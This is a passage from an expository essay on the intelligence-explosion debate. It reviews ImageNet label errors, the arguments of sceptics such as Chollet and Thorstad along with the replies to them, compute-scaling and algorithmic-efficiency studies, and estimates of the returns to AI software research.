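Researchers had also been using the same test images to choose their designs for almost a decade, so the systems might have become good at those particular images and not much better at recognising things in general. To test this, Recht and colleagues collected new test images from the original sources, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

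Every system did worse on the new images, losing 3 to 15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop cancelled out roughly five years of progress. But the ranking of the systems hardly changed. A system that was one point better than another on the old images was typically 1.7 points better on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points better on the new ImageNet ones. If the later systems had merely adapted to the old test, their advantage should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they almost exactly reproduced the old ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of the new candidate images.

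They also described the results as free of diminishing returns, but this too depends on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. On the old CIFAR-10 images, an early convolutional network had an error rate of 11.5 percent and the best system 1.6 percent, a difference of 9.9 percentage points, or a factor of about seven. On the new images, the error rates were 22.5 and 4.5 percent, a difference of 18 percentage points, or a factor of five.

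Recht and colleagues' finding of real gains on new images is compatible with Beyer and colleagues' 2020 finding that gains were partly illusory. Recht and colleagues collected new photographs but had people label them in the old way, so a system that had learned the labellers' habits would have kept that advantage. The systems Beyer and colleagues tested were also more accurate, and so closer to the point where bad labels matter most.

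Some of the remaining mistakes are real. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one leading system made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs, after allowing for pictures with more than one correct label. In 298 cases, they found that the system's answer was right or arguable, or that the official label was wrong. For example, they thought "bagel" was a reasonable answer for an unbaked bagel officially labelled "dough". The system was close to the best possible score, but about 40 percent of the other 378 mistakes, or roughly 150, were plainly wrong to a human eye, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

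Researchers still report ImageNet results, now usually as top-1 accuracy. In the 2020 study, a combination of the three best systems reached 89.0 percent. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems, and the best, a network called EVA-02, scored 91.3 percent. By the researchers' count, about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of images that show none of the 1,000 categories.

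Volkov and colleagues left those empty images out of the scores. The official label is acceptable for 91.4 percent of the remaining images, so a system that never made a mistake could score no higher than that. EVA-02 almost reached this limit despite making mistakes. It was right about 97 percent of the time on the images with acceptable labels, which accounts for at most 88.5 points of its score. The other three points or so must come from images where EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the official label. At this level, a higher score is no longer good evidence that a system is better, even at classifying images.

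### What a lower error rate is worth

Even a perfectly measured error rate does not show how useful a system is. The computer scientist Edward Felten offered a simple model of this in 2018, in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Let a right answer be worth R and a wrong one W. A decision-maker with error rate e then produces, on average,

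(1 − e)R + eW = R − e(R − W)

per decision. Human error stays constant, AI error falls exponentially, and people use whichever is more accurate. AI adds nothing until it overtakes people. The value of each decision then climbs steeply and levels off as it approaches R. The first halving of the error after the crossover brings half of all the improvement that AI can ever make to the task, and the first three halvings bring seven-eighths of it. Over a long period the effect looks like a single step up. Felten took this as a reason to doubt that falling error rates point to an intelligence explosion.

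In a simple example, humans have an error rate of 5 percent, and an AI's error rate starts at 20 percent and halves four times. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected value of a decision equals the accuracy of the human or the AI, whichever is higher.

| AI error | Best available accuracy | Cases the AI handles per error | Steps in a row the AI completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
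| 20% | 95% (human) | 5 | 3 |
| 10% | 95% (human) | 10 | 7 |
| 5% | 95% (either) | 20 | 14 |
| 2.5% | 97.5% (AI) | 40 | 27 |
| 1.25% | 98.75% (AI) | 80 | 55 |

The second column looks like a plateau with a small rise at the end, while the third doubles each time and looks like the start of enormous growth. Both describe the same AI, so a sceptic could publish the second column and an alarmist the third, both with correct numbers.

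The choice between them depends on what people want the system for. If someone wants a pile of unrelated photographs sorted, each mistake costs the same and the second column is the right one. If one mistake ruins a long job, the last column matters more. It uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A system that gets each step right with probability p completes H steps in a row with probability p to the power H. Setting this equal to one half gives

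H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

so a system with 95 percent accuracy per step gets through about 14 steps half the time. Small gains in accuracy near the ceiling then produce large gains in the length of job that a system can finish.

The formula assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption is false for real language models. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. A mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step. If it had stayed 99 percent accurate at each step, its success rate would have taken about 69 steps to fall to half, but it fell below half within 15. Models became more likely to make a mistake when the text they were working from included their earlier mistakes. Models that reason at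 length before answering did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, managed more than 2,100 steps. The doubling in the last column therefore describes a simple case, and a real system may do much better or worse.

Felten's model leaves out some ways AI can be useful, as he partly acknowledged. Doing one task better may help with others, and people may use a product more when it improves. The assumption that AI adds nothing until it overtakes people is also doubtful. GoogLeNet was less accurate than the trained annotator, so in the model it would have been worthless, but both failed on only 30 of 1,500 images. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust could have cut the annotator's error rate from 5.1 percent to 2 percent. A less accurate system may also be worth using because it is cheaper or faster than a person.

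One reader replied to Felten that a sudden jump from less useful than people to nearly perfect might be what others mean by a singularity, if it happened in most fields at once. The model can't be used to assess this possibility because it describes a single task. It also assumes a highest possible score. Image labelling has one, but nobody knows of a comparable limit for the design of learning algorithms, or how close today's methods would be to it.

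### From error rates to AI research

Sceptics who infer from slow gains on ImageNet that runaway improvement is far off are assuming that a system's error rate on photographs indicates how much it can contribute to AI research. Volkov and colleagues found a good counterexample when they also tested GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. It matched the original label on only 72.5 percent of the images, nearly 19 points behind EVA-02, and corrected labels raised its score to 77.6 percent, still well behind. Yet only GPT-5.4 could take part in a self-improvement loop, because it can write computer programs, including ones that train neural networks, while the version of EVA-02 in this test can only choose among 1,000 categories.

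From 2010 to 2017 the winning error rate halved about every 23 months. That is fast by most standards, but it isn't evidence of self-improvement, because the winning networks could only label pictures and none helped design the next. Search programs designed some later classifiers, including the one with the highest ImageNet score in the 2019 study, but those programs were separate from the classifiers they produced.

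The competition did speed up AI research in a different way. Beyer and colleagues note that techniques that did well on ImageNet usually worked on other problems too. AlexNet's success convinced people to build large neural networks.

According to Park and colleagues, the number of entries to the competition, across all its tasks, rose from 35 in 2010 to 172 in 2016. The error kept falling at a fairly steady proportional rate while far more people worked on it, as one would expect if improvements were getting harder to find and each further halving took more effort. But entries are a crude measure of effort, and many of the teams were trying similar ideas.

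## 2016 to 2024: the case for diminishing returns

From 2016, several writers argued against an intelligence explosion on grounds more general than the image benchmarks. Some tried to show that an explosion is impossible. Others argued that self-improvement would be slow, or that nobody had given good enough reasons to expect it to be fast. Such sceptics could still expect AI to become very capable. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought humans might have to do much of the programming themselves, with no runaway growth.

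### Arguments that an explosion is impossible

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, went furthest, arguing in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a machine cannot become more and more intelligent by itself. He reasoned that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a particular problem to solve. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He also noted that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, and concluded that they are limited by their surroundings rather than their brains.

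Yudkowsky answered almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds where the past is no guide to the future. In most of them, a coin that has landed heads a million times is as likely to land tails next as heads. The real world has patterns, so a method that can find more kinds of pattern will do better on most real problems. For example, neither humans nor octopuses evolved on the Moon, but only humans can walk there.

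As for people with high IQs, Yudkowsky argued that human brains are so similar that we can learn little from the gap between an average person and a genius about what a different kind of mind could do. In three days of playing against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero reinvented the strategy of Go well enough to beat the world's best players, which no genius could do alone. This is good evidence that the best human performance is not a natural limit. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a computer can play millions of games of Go in a few days and determine exactly who won each one, while a single test of a new way to train a large network may take weeks.

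Chollet's other main argument was that self-improving systems are already common and do not explode. Robots help build better robots, and money helps investors make more money. Science produces better tools for doing science, yet by his estimate physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000, despite exponentially growing effort. His explanation is that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck, a point he repeated in an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*.

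Yudkowsky replied to Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially by pointing out that world economic output has. This refutes the claim, but an economy that takes decades to double is not exploding. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had not sped up. He blamed human institutions and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from the beginning, whereas software can copy what it knows. He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments. The guess is not based on data, but it shows that a severe bottleneck is compatible with an explosion, since progress at that speed would fit 50 years of work into one.

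Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* gives a more precise reason why a system might gain little by working on itself. Benthall considered a system that makes predictions using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs in the light of evidence. He listed four things it could improve:

- **Accuracy.** The system can do the calculation more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
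- **Starting beliefs.** It has no intelligent way to improve these, because any good reason to change them would itself be evidence.
- **Data.** More and better data would help, but the system must collect it from the outside world.

Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times out of ten. Thinking about those ten tosses for a million years won't reveal much more about the coin, but another hundred tosses will.

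These limits exist, but Benthall did not show that any system is close to them. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, which suggests that today's learning methods waste much of their data. An AI could improve greatly by finding less wasteful methods. Replying to Chollet, Yudkowsky made a similar point that a mind needs some experience to learn anything, but not necessarily a lot.

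Walsh suggests that intelligence itself may have limits, and sees little reason to think they lie far above the human level. Ord lists several limits that might stop an intelligence explosion, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the available training data. Some of these could stop it early, but the existence of a limit does not show that the limit is low. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of inferring safety from a limit "bounded, therefore harmless". His example is a supernova, whose heat is finite but far more than a fireproof suit can withstand.

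Other sceptics appealed to computational complexity, the study of how quickly problems become harder as they get bigger. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to choose from. With 20 cities, there are about 60 million billion. Walsh argued that even exponential improvement is not enough to overcome problems like this. The writer Ramez Naam applied the idea to AI design. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

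The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Naam's AI could do better by copying itself. Branwen pointed out that the theorems mostly concern perfect answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. Small advantages can also add up. Going by their ratings, the chess program Komodo would beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, in about 94 percent of single games and 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and humans came to dominate the planet even though each extra neuron may have added less than the one before.

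Branwen's examples make it hard to argue that AI must stay weak because its problems are hard, but they do not show that each AI could build its successor more easily than the last one did. Two of Branwen's other suggestions, using more hardware and running more copies, take time and money, so they do little to counter the claim that progress will be slow.

### Arguments that self-improvement would be slow

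In a January 2018 post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten used chess to argue that self-improvement would be slow. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of the time. From the 1980s onwards, the ratings of the best chess programs rose almost linearly, even though computing power grew exponentially and the algorithms improved at a similar rate.

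Felten asked what would happen if designing AI were like chess. A machine's skill as a designer would then rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I. If we choose units to keep the formula simple, its intelligence grows at the rate

dI/dt = log I

To see how far it gets by time T:

1. Each small gain dI takes a time of dI ÷ log I, so T is the sum of all these small times.
2. The logarithm changes very slowly when I is large, so this sum is roughly I ÷ log I. That makes I roughly T × log I.
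3. I is therefore bigger than T, but not by enough to make much difference to its logarithm. Replacing log I with log T gives I ≈ T log T.

This comes to about 6,900 at T = 1,000 and about 13.8 million at T = 1,000,000. The average speed of growth only doubles over a period a thousand times as long.

One weakness of this argument is that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against any fixed opponent grow exponentially. Walsh had noted two years earlier that exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale.

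The equation also assumes that a designer of fixed ability adds a fixed amount each year. But computer engineers, who were not becoming more intelligent, increased computing power by about 60 percent a year, by Felten's own figures. Suppose that an AI's design skill rises only with the logarithm of its efficiency, A, as in chess, but that it improves its efficiency by a percentage each year, as those engineers did. The equation then becomes dA/dt = A log A, and Ord shows that this makes A grow faster than any exponential. Starting from 10, Felten's equation reaches about 18 after three units of time, while this one reaches a 21-digit number.

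The chess record doesn't show which equation is right for AI design. Felten admitted that nobody knows whether designing machines is like chess, though he found it "very plausible". He concluded that people who expect an explosion have to explain why designing machines is different from chess.

Walsh gave other reasons to expect slow progress. One was the gap in Good's argument, which is that gains may never add up to much if they shrink with each generation. This gap shows only that an explosion need not happen. Walsh also argued that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) answers that an AI might have better ways of representing the world, and so think better as well as faster. The dog example is also a poor guide to an AI that can already do research, because that AI would get more done if it ran faster.

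One of Walsh's best arguments was that being good at a task is different from being good at learning. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and objects, but this "has not lead to an improvement in deep learning itself", because humans had worked out every improvement to the algorithms. This argument applied to the ImageNet winners but would not apply to a system whose task is to write and test training programs. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) matched each of Walsh's six arguments with similar ones from his own earlier paper, but still leaned towards expecting a singularity.

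The science fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a conclusion like Chollet's in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang thought some of the alleged dangers of AI were unwarranted. One of Chiang's examples was a compiler that compiles its own code. It may become faster the first time, but a second pass changes nothing, because the faster version follows the same rules and produces the same instructions. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program stops improving in much the same way. Chiang argued that real recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, where people build on one another's inventions. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang, mostly agrees with him about this.

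The compiler stops improving because it cannot invent new rules. An AI that could invent them, as compiler engineers do, would not have to stop after one round. Chiang may be right that improvement takes a whole civilisation of researchers. But if AI systems could do the research, companies could run huge numbers of them, and the loop he describes might run much faster.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

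The best evidence for diminishing returns comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in many industries, products and firms. Almost everywhere, effort was rising and each researcher was achieving less. For example, doubling computer chip density at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

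Diminishing returns are part of the most detailed case against an intelligence explosion so far, made by the philosopher David Thorstad in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argued that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty as human researchers, because it comes from the problems themselves.

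Thorstad is probably right that improvements will get harder to find, but progress can speed up anyway. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, pointed out that the amount of research AI systems do might grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. The table shows how this works, assuming that AI does all the research, that every doubling of its efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The last column gives r, the returns to research effort.

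| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months | 1.7 |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 1 |
| 3 times as much | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months | 0.6 |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but progress slows down only in the last.

In these terms, the chip figures are less discouraging than they look. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling required only about 15 percent more researchers than the last. If research capacity had doubled along with chip density, each doubling would have taken much less time than the one before. Research capacity didn't grow that fast because chips don't design chips by themselves. Research on AI software may also have lower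 returns than research on chips did, and several economists have since tried to measure those returns.

There is also some doubt about whether ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. On average, the number of patents per unit of research spending and effort rose, but firms' growth after allowing for their patents fell. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead.

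Patents are a poor measure of ideas, since a firm can patent something trivial, so Fort and colleagues' result does not overturn the earlier one. If ideas are running out, AI companies will have the same problem. But if growth has slowed because new products are harder to sell, we can infer little from the slowdown about AI research, where a company can use a better training method as soon as it finds one.

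### Bottlenecks, small gains and the burden of proof

Thorstad's next objection was that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can go. If nine-tenths of the steps in a computation become instant and the rest can't speed up, the whole computation becomes only ten times faster. The same applies to building hardware, which involves mining, constructing factories and generating electricity. He did not think it plausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

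This is a strong argument against anything happening overnight, but Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up in AI research would bring a decade of progress every year, along with many of the same dangers. Thorstad rejects a much stronger hypothesis, that growth will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. One reader of the digest asked why an explosion would need to last more than a few days. The answer there was that a short one might end like the growth of world population, with an impressive result but no complete break with the past. That may be so, but it leaves open how much growth would be enough for humans to lose control.

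Thorstad also extended Felten's point about chess to other fields. He cited Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, Thorstad wrote, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he thought many people would find implausible.

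However, progress also depends on how many AIs are doing research. Once an AI is good enough to do useful research, making it twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips. This doubles the research labour, even if each copy is no more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower limit, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles their output, because some duplicate one another's work.

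Thorstad mainly concluded that the prediction of an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders had not produced the evidence it needs, though he did not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. For instance, Chalmers's evidence that better designers build proportionately better systems was that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person of the time would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

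Thorstad was also unconvinced by Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, such as an AI's ability to read the entire Library of Congress. He accepted that this would help, but noted that humanity already has all those books and has made only limited progress with them.

The commenter on *Summary* disagreed that the claim is extraordinary. Some economic historians think that the world economy's growth has been accelerating over the very long run, so a further acceleration would continue an old pattern. Thorstad answers that such patterns end, as the one in population did. Long-run history therefore doesn't help either side much, but Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers holds up well, because a single example from the 1940s cannot show that returns will stay high through many generations of AI.

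Better measurements would help, but they might not settle the matter. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited range can't prove or rule out an explosion, because returns may rise or fall later. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise cautions that gains over a few generations of AI do not guarantee sustained acceleration. Some relevant data existed by 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) called it mixed, but found some evidence that the returns to software research could be high enough for hyperbolic growth.

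## 2018 to 2025: what each gain in accuracy cost

ImageNet error rates show how accurate image classifiers became, but not how much compute they needed. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. If classifiers improved only because companies bought more chips, progress should slow when companies run out of money to buy them, and an AI with no extra chips could do little to improve its successor. But an AI that could do researchers' jobs might find ways to do more with the same chips, if researchers had also been finding them. From 2020, several groups used the classification record to separate these two causes.

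### The price of fewer errors

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues analysed 1,058 research papers on image classification and four other tasks. On ImageNet, compute rose with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute. The 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent is 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to between 128 and about 15,000 times as much compute.

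Theory explains part of this cost:

1. A system's error shrinks at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.
2. These networks work best with more weights than examples, so four times as many examples call for about four times as many weights.
3. The cost of training is proportional to the number of examples times the number of weights, so it rises 16-fold.

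The real cost was far above 16-fold, which Thompson and colleagues took as a sign that better methods might save a great deal.

"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" (2020) projected the cost of further progress on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. The best system in its data had an error rate of 11.5 percent and cost about $1 million to train. Reaching 5 percent would take about 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion. Reaching 1 percent would cost about a million times what the world economy produces in a year. The paper described such spending as unlikely and concluded that progress along existing lines was becoming unsustainable.

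These must be top-1 errors, since the 2017 contest winner already had a top-5 error of 2.25 percent. The projection also depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of nine, cutting the error from 11.5 to 5 percent takes only about 1,800 times more compute. The 100,000 figure fits an exponent of about 14, which Thompson and colleagues found when they estimated compute from the number of chips, their speed and the training time.

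Wrong labels make gains in accuracy look harder to achieve than they are. If Northcutt and colleagues' count of wrong labels is right, even a perfect classifier would miss the 5 percent error target. Suppose 6 percentage points of the error come from wrong labels. A system whose measured error falls from 11.5 to 8.75 percent has then halved its real mistakes, from 5.5 to 2.75 points, but its measured error has fallen by only about a quarter.

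### The price of a fixed result

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared how much compute older and newer designs need to get the same result. They trained AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, and a series of later networks, and counted the calculations each needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times fewer calculations than AlexNet. It needed one twenty-second as many passes through the training photographs, and each pass took half as many calculations.

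Algorithmic efficiency rose 44-fold in seven years, doubling every 16 months. Hardware efficiency would have risen only 11-fold at the traditional Moore's law pace of one doubling every two years.

The exact figure depends on when AlexNet's training is counted as finished. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its designers had stopped there. The pace of improvement is more reliable. The compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, fell 10-fold, with efficiency doubling every 17 months. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed result fell 61-fold in three years.

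Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found even faster progress. They used published results from more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers to fit a formula that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Better algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 percent of the improvement from one well-known classifier to another, and additional compute accounted for most of the rest.

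Hernandez and Brown's 16 months lies within that interval, and Erdil and Besiroglu think the choice of target explains part of the difference. In their illustration, the halving time is 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60 percent and 0.67 months, or about 20 days, for 88 percent. An old design might need an astronomical amount of compute to reach 88 percent, so any new design that gets there counts as an enormous saving in compute, and a hard enough target can produce almost any estimated rate of progress.

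### A wall and rapid progress in the same data

Thompson and colleagues' results seem to show a barrier to further progress, while the other two studies show rapid progress, but both can be right. Thompson and colleagues also found that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as using about ten times more compute, which is equivalent to doubling compute roughly every 11 months. The table combines this rate with their estimate that halving the error takes 512 times more compute. It sets the compute needed today for an error of 10 percent at 1.

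| | 10% error | 5% error | 2.5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 512 | 262,144 |
| In 3 years | 0.1 | 51 | 26,214 |
| In 6 years | 0.01 | 5.1 | 2,621 |
| In 9 years | 0.001 | 0.5 | 262 |

Each improvement across the top row costs far more than the last, but the cost falls steeply down every column. After about eight years, reaching an error of 5 percent costs no more than reaching 10 percent does today, even without buying more chips.

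The table assumes that better algorithms help as much with new records as with old results. Thompson and colleagues doubted this and suspected that finding better algorithms might itself take more and more compute.

The columns matter more than the rows for an intelligence explosion, because an AI company with a fixed stock of chips benefits directly from algorithms that need less compute. But a steady fall in the compute needed isn't evidence of an explosion if sustaining it took ever more researchers, as progress in computer chips did. To tell whether it did, we have to compare the gains with the research effort behind them.

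### The returns to research effort

Economists often describe the link between research and progress with an equation called the Jones model:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency and E is research effort. The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster progress gets when effort increases. Doubling effort makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly improvements get harder to find.

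Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and effort stays the same, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. To keep growth steady, effort has to rise:

1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the bottom of the fraction by 2^β.
2. Each doubling of effort multiplies the top by 2^λ.
3. The two cancel out if efficiency doubles λ/β times whenever effort doubles once.

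This ratio, λ/β, is r, the returns to research effort. In a field with steady progress, dividing the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times effort doubled therefore gives a rough estimate of r.

Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain is about 5.5 doublings. Suppose, for illustration, that research effort grew 16-fold over the same seven years, which is 4 doublings. Then r is 5.5 ÷ 4, or about 1.4. If effort had instead grown 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings, r would be about 0.8. The 44-fold gain is therefore compatible with an r above or below 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

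Real figures for research effort are hard to find. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, about 2.5 doublings, while efficiency rose 25-fold, about 4.6 doublings. That would make r about 1.8. But most of the money did not go toward training image classifiers with less compute, and much of the research took place outside start-ups, in universities and large companies.

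Dividing one growth rate by the other can also mislead when progress is not steady. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho warn that this shortcut probably overstates the returns in computer chess by a lot. They fitted the whole equation instead. Their best data, from the chess program Stockfish, gave an r of 0.825. For computer vision, their 90 percent interval ran from 0.821 to 2.420, which includes everything from a slowdown to strong acceleration.

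Chess has unusually good data because programs receive new ratings all the time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that most fields of software lack frequent measurements of progress.

### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the method to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Ho and Whitfill wrote it for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

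Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the papers published each year in each field, using a catalogue called OpenAlex. For language models, they counted papers that the catalogue files under both natural language processing and deep learning. They measured results using existing estimates of how fast each field's software was becoming more efficient. These estimates give only a single average rate for each field, so many combinations of λ and β fit the data. Ho and Whitfill therefore started with a wide range of possible values and worked out which were most probable given the data.

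Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Chan and colleagues list the 90 percent intervals without naming the fields, so the table lists them on the assumption that they follow Ho and Whitfill's order. It also lists the intervals after a correction for compute.

| Field | 90% interval for r | After cutting r to a third |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.24 to 0.70 |
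| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 | 0.13 to 0.90 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.36 to 1.07 |

Before the correction, all three central estimates are above 1, as is the whole interval for language models. Taken at face value, these estimates favour an explosion.

The correction is necessary because research needs both people and compute for experiments. In the past, the two grew together, so the estimates show what happens when both increase. In a software-driven explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly while the number of chips stayed roughly fixed.

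Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case in which research input is L^(1/3) × K^(2/3), where L is labour and K is compute for experiments. Doubling both doubles the input, but doubling only labour multiplies it by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. It therefore takes three doublings of labour to match one doubling of both, which cuts r to a third of its previous value. The central estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and only the very top of the interval for language models remains above 1.

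The exponent of two-thirds comes from OpenAI's budget. In 2024 the company spent about $1 billion on compute for research and $700 million on salaries, so compute was 59 percent of the total. A more careful calculation, which includes shares given to staff and counts only research staff, puts compute's share at about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill took a figure in between. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its contribution to output, but one company's budget in a single year is weak evidence for a rule about all AI research.

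The rule might also be too pessimistic if researchers can learn nearly as much from smaller experiments, because a shortage of chips would then slow progress less. It might be too optimistic if they need large experiments, since extra AI researchers would eventually add almost nothing, whatever the value of r. Economists have since studied compute bottlenecks in more detail.

Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure effort directly, using OpenAI's headcount and compute spending after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Headcount grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute spending about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of language models about 3-fold. Weighting compute at two-thirds and assuming steady progress gives an r of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate based on papers. Correcting for a fixed stock of chips would lower it to about 0.3.

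### What could make the estimates wrong

Ideas often cross from one field to another. Language models use residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, and much of the inspiration for these came from work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work. The OpenAI figures similarly leave out academic research, which the company often builds on.

Omitting some research effort distorts r only if that effort grew at a different rate from the rest. Ho and Whitfill think that the number of researchers and the amount of compute both probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, including universities would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r. Counting papers from more fields would not solve the problem, because many of those papers contributed nothing to language models.

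The assumption of constant progress is harder to correct. Erdil and Besiroglu made it because they had too few classifiers from the early years to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warned that their result does not show the pace was constant. Ho and Whitfill assumed it too, although they suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. Because both estimates are averages over the whole period, they cannot show whether r is rising or falling.

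The separate values of λ and β are also suspicious. Chan and colleagues report averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three fields. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio is more reliable than either value alone.

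Another problem is that the estimates measure the compute needed to train an AI. The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the compute needed to run one, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research into reducing that has similar returns. Hernandez and Brown offer a little evidence that the two fall at similar rates. For AlexNet-level accuracy, the compute needed to classify a picture fell 18-fold in five years, halving about every 15 months. They had only a few data points, all from image classification.

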